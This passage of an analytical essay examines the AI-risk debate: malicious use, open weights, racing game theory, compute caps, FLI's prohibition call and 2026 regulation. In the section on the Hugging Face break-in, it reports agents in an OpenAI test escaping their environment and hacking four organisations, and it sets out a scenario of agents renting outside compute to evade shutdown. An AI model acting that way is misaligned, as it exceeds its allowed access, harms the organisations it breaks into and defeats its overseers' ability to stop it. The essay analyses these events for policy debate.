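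In the example's terms, LeCun expects *q* to stay very low. Whether the number of defenders can keep it that low depends on the kind of attack. Removing 95% of terrorist propaganda from a social network is useful, but stopping 95% of attempts to release a deadly virus is not enough. Defenders also need AI they can trust. Bengio agreed that AI could help detect pathogens and secure computers, but he did not consider it a "silver bullet" and thought such defences would first require AI that is safe and aligned. He worried most about a sudden jump in ability that would put whoever had the new system far ahead of everyone else's defences.

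LeCun also argued that safety is an engineering problem. Nobody in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe, because nobody had yet built one, and decades of work later made jets very reliable. He expected developers to build AI gradually in the same way, starting with systems much less intelligent than people and testing each stage before the next. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of accidents, provided that developers do test each stage and the errors stay small, but it doesn't address malice, since a pilot can deliberately crash a reliable aircraft. LeCun came close to admitting this in his interview with The Hub, where he said "there is no incentive to build dangerous machines, except if you have bad intentions".

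LeCun's confidence also rested on a possible solution that nobody had built, so he could not say whether it worked. He called language models like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. The five years are not over, but the leading models are still language models. If he was right about them, the world is now distributing systems that he thought nobody could make safe.

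Mitchell considered the bad actor "the only plausible" of the other side's scenarios, but doubted that AI gave such a person any special power. She argued on stage that information on making weapons is already available and that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI. In her view, any attack would also have to get through the many layers of institutions and technology that make society resilient.

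Many people can look up how somebody made a weapon, but far fewer have the skill and patience to make one. A capable AI could supply much of what they lack, which weakens the point about information. Tegmark told The Hub that AI could do a year's research in nine hours, and that somebody could use it to design a new biological weapon. He gave no source for the figure. An attacker would still need materials and equipment, so Mitchell's layers of protection still matter. Bengio suggested adding another layer by requiring buyers of synthetic biology products to register, but he also noted that existing protections were developed against human attackers and might not hold against a stronger intelligence.

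On stage, Tegmark pressed LeCun on how he would stop people from giving AI harmful goals, and asked both opponents for their plans against all three routes. He also repeated the letter's demand that developers prove safety first, citing the rules for new medicines, but such a rule wouldn't show how large the risk is. Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained on the podcast MLST that Tegmark never credibly explained how AI's "blast radius" would lead to human extinction. They were right about malicious use. Tegmark did not explain how the mass shooter's AI would produce a weapon, spread it and overcome the defenders, so his audience had no way to estimate *q*. The complaint is less fair to his account of competition, in which each step follows from ordinary commercial or military pressure.

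### Open weights and the defenders' head start

LeCun also wanted the most capable AI to be open. He compared future systems to Wikipedia, which people trust because many people can contribute to it and check it. Meta released Llama 2 the following month. 3M Health Information Systems reported that any person or company could download the model's three versions after identifying themselves and agreeing not to misuse them. These requirements might deter a careless user, but someone planning mass murder would presumably lie.

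Bengio proposed the opposite for large general-purpose systems that people could turn into weapons, saying that developers should publish neither their code nor their parameters. Systems shown to be safe could still be shared. FLI's April 2023 policy paper had focused on leaks and had no specific rule for deliberate publication. On stage, though, Tegmark explicitly warned about malicious use of open-source superintelligence, and it would make little sense to punish a leaker while allowing the developer to publish the same file.

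Withholding a model's weights does not keep its abilities scarce for long, because the best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only some months. Defenders can still use those months to prepare.

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In a review published that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations thus had about two months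 before wide release. A company can enforce such safeguards only while the model stays on computers it controls, so it could not enforce them on an open-weight model.

An emergency in October 2026 tested how well defenders could cope. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes, which came out on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation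 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

This went much more as LeCun and Mitchell would have predicted than as Tegmark feared. Defenders used AI to find the flaws, and institutions reacted quickly. The attempts were also far from independent, since one fix protects every site that installs it. But five days is a short time, and the defenders were fortunate to find the flaws first. Software is also unusually easy to repair. Programmers can send a fix around the world in hours, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute, even when rushed. A head start of a few months therefore helps a great deal against hackers but may do little against somebody with a biological weapon.

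## FLI's case for binding limits since 2024

The argument about China also involves the idea of a head start. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

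In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark called this plan a delusion. He had already described the contest as a "suicide race" in his Time essay. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he argued, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively once either one wins, because the winner cannot control what it has built. Tegmark also argued that an American sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would cut corners on safety.

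### When racing pays

A simple game shows when he is right. Its scores are only illustrative, and Tegmark gives none. Two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it scores 10 and its rival −10. If the winner loses control, both score −100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. With *c* as the chance that the winner keeps control, a country's average scores are:

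racing alone = 110*c* − 100

holding back while the rival races = 90*c* − 100

both racing = 100*c* − 100

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 |
| 50% | 0 | −45 | −55 | −50 |
| 10% | 0 | −89 | −91 | −90 |

In the top row, which represents an ordinary arms race, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. That is still true at 95%, although both countries would then be better off if neither raced. Below about 91%, racing alone scores less than 0, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country whose rival races risks disaster either way and might at least win if it races too.

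A country therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above *c* ÷ (10 × (1 − *c*)). This threshold is 10% when *c* is 50%, 40% when *c* is 80%, and 90% when *c* is 90%. Verification matters most to governments that are fairly confident of keeping control, which are also the most tempted to race.

Tegmark hopes that less trust will be enough. He expects the United States and China each to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to coordinate later. In the game, holding back against a racing rival is the better choice only if a second racer lowers *c* by more than a tenth, for example from 50% to below 45%. Racers who cut corners might well lower it that much. But a government that considers itself the more careful racer will conclude that it should race.

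The two sides disagree mainly about *c*. Tegmark observes that supporters of the entente agree that machines smarter than people could take over, but predict that they will keep control. In a 2025 debate hosted by Liron Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he said that Amodei had spoken of a 15% to 25% risk. If all of that were loss of control, racing alone would score between −6.5 and −17.5. The scores also matter, and a reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement was over whether losing control is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. When *c* is 50%, scoring a Chinese victory at −50 instead of −10 raises the confidence needed in China's restraint from 10% to 25%.

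Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he still opposes a general pause. President Trump has not moved, and said in July 2026 that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark replied in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and so will everyone else. He added that the Chinese government likes being in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. That is plausible, but it assumes that Chinese leaders share his estimate of *c*. He also noted that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made nuclear agreements without much trust. Those agreements covered missiles, which each side could count, and FLI's nearest equivalent is compute.

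### Aguirre's thresholds

Aguirre (2025) gives the most detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and strictly control AGI, which he defines as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight. Generality is a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody deliberately trained. Intelligence means matching human experts. A self-driving car has autonomy, GPT-4 had generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence. Aguirre thinks that people can manage tools like these and that the worst dangers come from systems with all three properties.

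Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* turn this into rules:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
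| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The proposal would cap training a model at 10²⁷ operations and running it at 10²⁰ operations a second until an international agreement lifted the caps. Developers would have to register any training run above 10²⁵ operations. Clusters of chips capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The chips could help enforce these rules, for example by revealing their location. If a chip returns a signed message within a given time, it can be no farther away than light could have travelled in that time, so a few stations could work out where it is.

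Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove fault. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. Safe harbours would return developers to ordinary liability if their systems were weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or used little enough compute in training and operation.

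### How long a compute cap lasts

The training cap already looks loose. Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the cap. Aguirre proposes a safe harbour from strict liability for low-compute models, with thresholds at least ten times below the caps. If regulators set the training threshold at 10²⁶, most of those Claude models might have escaped strict liability, provided they also ran below the corresponding speed limit. But Aguirre counts more compute than developers usually do, including the compute behind any larger model that supplied training data, so some of the models might have exceeded the threshold by his count.

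Better algorithms will loosen the cap further. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate,

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 6^*t*

After three years, a given capability needs 1/216 of the compute. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half of Aguirre's threshold for registration. The cap would then allow systems far more capable than those it was meant to stop, and developers could train the originally prohibited systems without telling a regulator.

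Aguirre anticipated this problem. In a footnote, he cites a much slower improvement in image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, and concedes that even this rate would soon make a compute limit useless if it applied to the most capable systems. He also writes in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that compute-based regulations "won't work forever". He proposes an international agency that could lower the cap. To keep up with sixfold gains, the agency would have to cut the cap by five-sixths every year, and each cut would bring more ordinary data centres under its control.

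A cap on individual models also lets companies use as much compute as they like for experiments, which produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting a company's total research compute might also slow efficiency gains. Aguirre's tiers provide some protection when the cap fails, because they cover autonomous, general and intelligent systems no matter how little compute went into them. But officials would then have to judge what a system can do, which is much harder than counting operations.

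### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement sets no thresholds. The prohibition could last indefinitely, whereas the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months.

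Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the supporters. The Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures on the statement by August 2026, more than four times as many as on the letter. Stuart Russell, who signed both, described the statement as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

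*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a poll that FLI published alongside the call. Only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and Tegmark concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since people can dislike the status quo for other reasons or have no opinion. A better figure is the 64% who wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

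FLI has also tried to broaden its coalition. In March, teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for AI that strengthens people and communities instead of replacing them. A broader coalition may help pass laws, but people who worry about jobs or children may not want the same laws as people who worry about extinction.

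By September FLI's demands were more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, but he did not list a compute cap.

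### A drug regulator for AI

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the statement in his debate with Tegmark. He objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably outlaw useful systems. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics and would be better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared.

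Tegmark replied that a law need only define the harms society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Developers would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that their system was safe enough, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Drug companies must look for side effects of every kind, so regulators did not need a special rule against medicines that deform babies' limbs to prevent another thalidomide.

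Ball doubted that this would work for something as general as AI. Aviation regulators check that turbines and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent standards would be for a general-purpose model. Tegmark pointed to nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can base such a calculation on tests of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record for AI takeovers. If no developer can make the calculation, Tegmark's licence amounts to a ban until somebody can. He accepts this in *The Hopium Wars*, where he compares AGI to a drug still awaiting approval.

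Ball also feared that interest groups would capture the regulator and block good models to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the outcome of those votes.

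Ball and Tegmark disagreed more about whether to wait before setting standards. Ball wanted courts to deal with harms first, and standards to grow out of experience over a decade or more. In the meantime, governments could control physical bottlenecks, for example by making DNA suppliers screen their orders. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everybody was extinct, and Ball conceded that liability works badly for the largest risks. Ball's own greatest fear was tyranny. He argued that safety researchers must build at least part of a dangerous system to study it, so a ban would leave that work to a licensed few, who might gain a monopoly on the most powerful technology. FLI has no easy answer to this, since a small group can misuse a closely guarded system too.

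Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. He cited his group's 2025 work on weaker AIs supervising stronger ones, which he said had found that control usually fails. The two estimates cover different outcomes, since people could lose control without dying, but that difference cannot explain most of the gap. Under the scores used above, racing is sensible if Ball's estimate is right but suicidal if Tegmark's is.

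Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. An incident the following summer showed why checking a model before release may be too late.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, AI agents left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach led OpenAI to pause training. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agents had worked on their task for four and a half days and had broken into four organisations, including Hugging Face. He said they had done no enormous harm, but called them a "canary in the coal mine".

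Aguirre said in KSEV Radio's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an agent could next rent computing power from an outside provider and run there, beyond its developer's reach. The provider might not know what it was hosting, so nobody would switch the agent off. The agent could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money to pay for them.

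Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought the incident much less mysterious. He said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI, also blamed negligence. They may well be right, but this does little to refute Tegmark, whose argument does not require an AI with an agenda of its own. A system that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never intended is dangerous enough, and companies in a race can be expected to neglect security. But Misra's diagnosis suggests a less restrictive remedy, since better containment might have prevented the break-in without any limit on capabilities.

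John Thickstun of Cornell University objected to Aguirre's scenario on practical grounds, because the most capable models need massive data centres and very few computers could host an escaped one. Tegmark says the agents commandeered several of Hugging Face's computer clusters, but an agent can use a cluster without running a copy of itself on it. Thickstun's objection is a good reason to think an internet takeover is unlikely soon, though it will weaken if capable models become cheaper to run, as they have so far. It also supports Aguirre's policy, because regulators can watch a small number of data centres more easily than millions of computers.

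By October Tegmark went further, arguing in an interview with the physicist Brian Keating that superintelligent AI would be a new species, able to copy itself and build the factories that make its robots. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), which summarises the interview, also reports him saying that the agents had found one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and quarrelled. He returned to the subject in November in the Future of Life Institute's *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. Misra attributed the agents' communication to training that had rewarded it. Their behaviour is evidence that groups of agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not plan, but not that they can survive and reproduce without people.

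### What is law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding. It prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, but Aguirre complains that it exempts military AI and does not forbid developing superintelligence.

In the United States, the strongest binding limits come from export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule restricts compute to hold back a rival, so it is closer to the entente than to FLI's plan. In June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing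 System* describes the result as licensing in practice, although the government's official framework for testing models before release is voluntary.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That agreement is also voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but Trump rejected any international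 scheme to govern it.

Congress has passed none of the three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Tegmark's drug-regulator model, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth as much compute to reach the same capability as when it passed.
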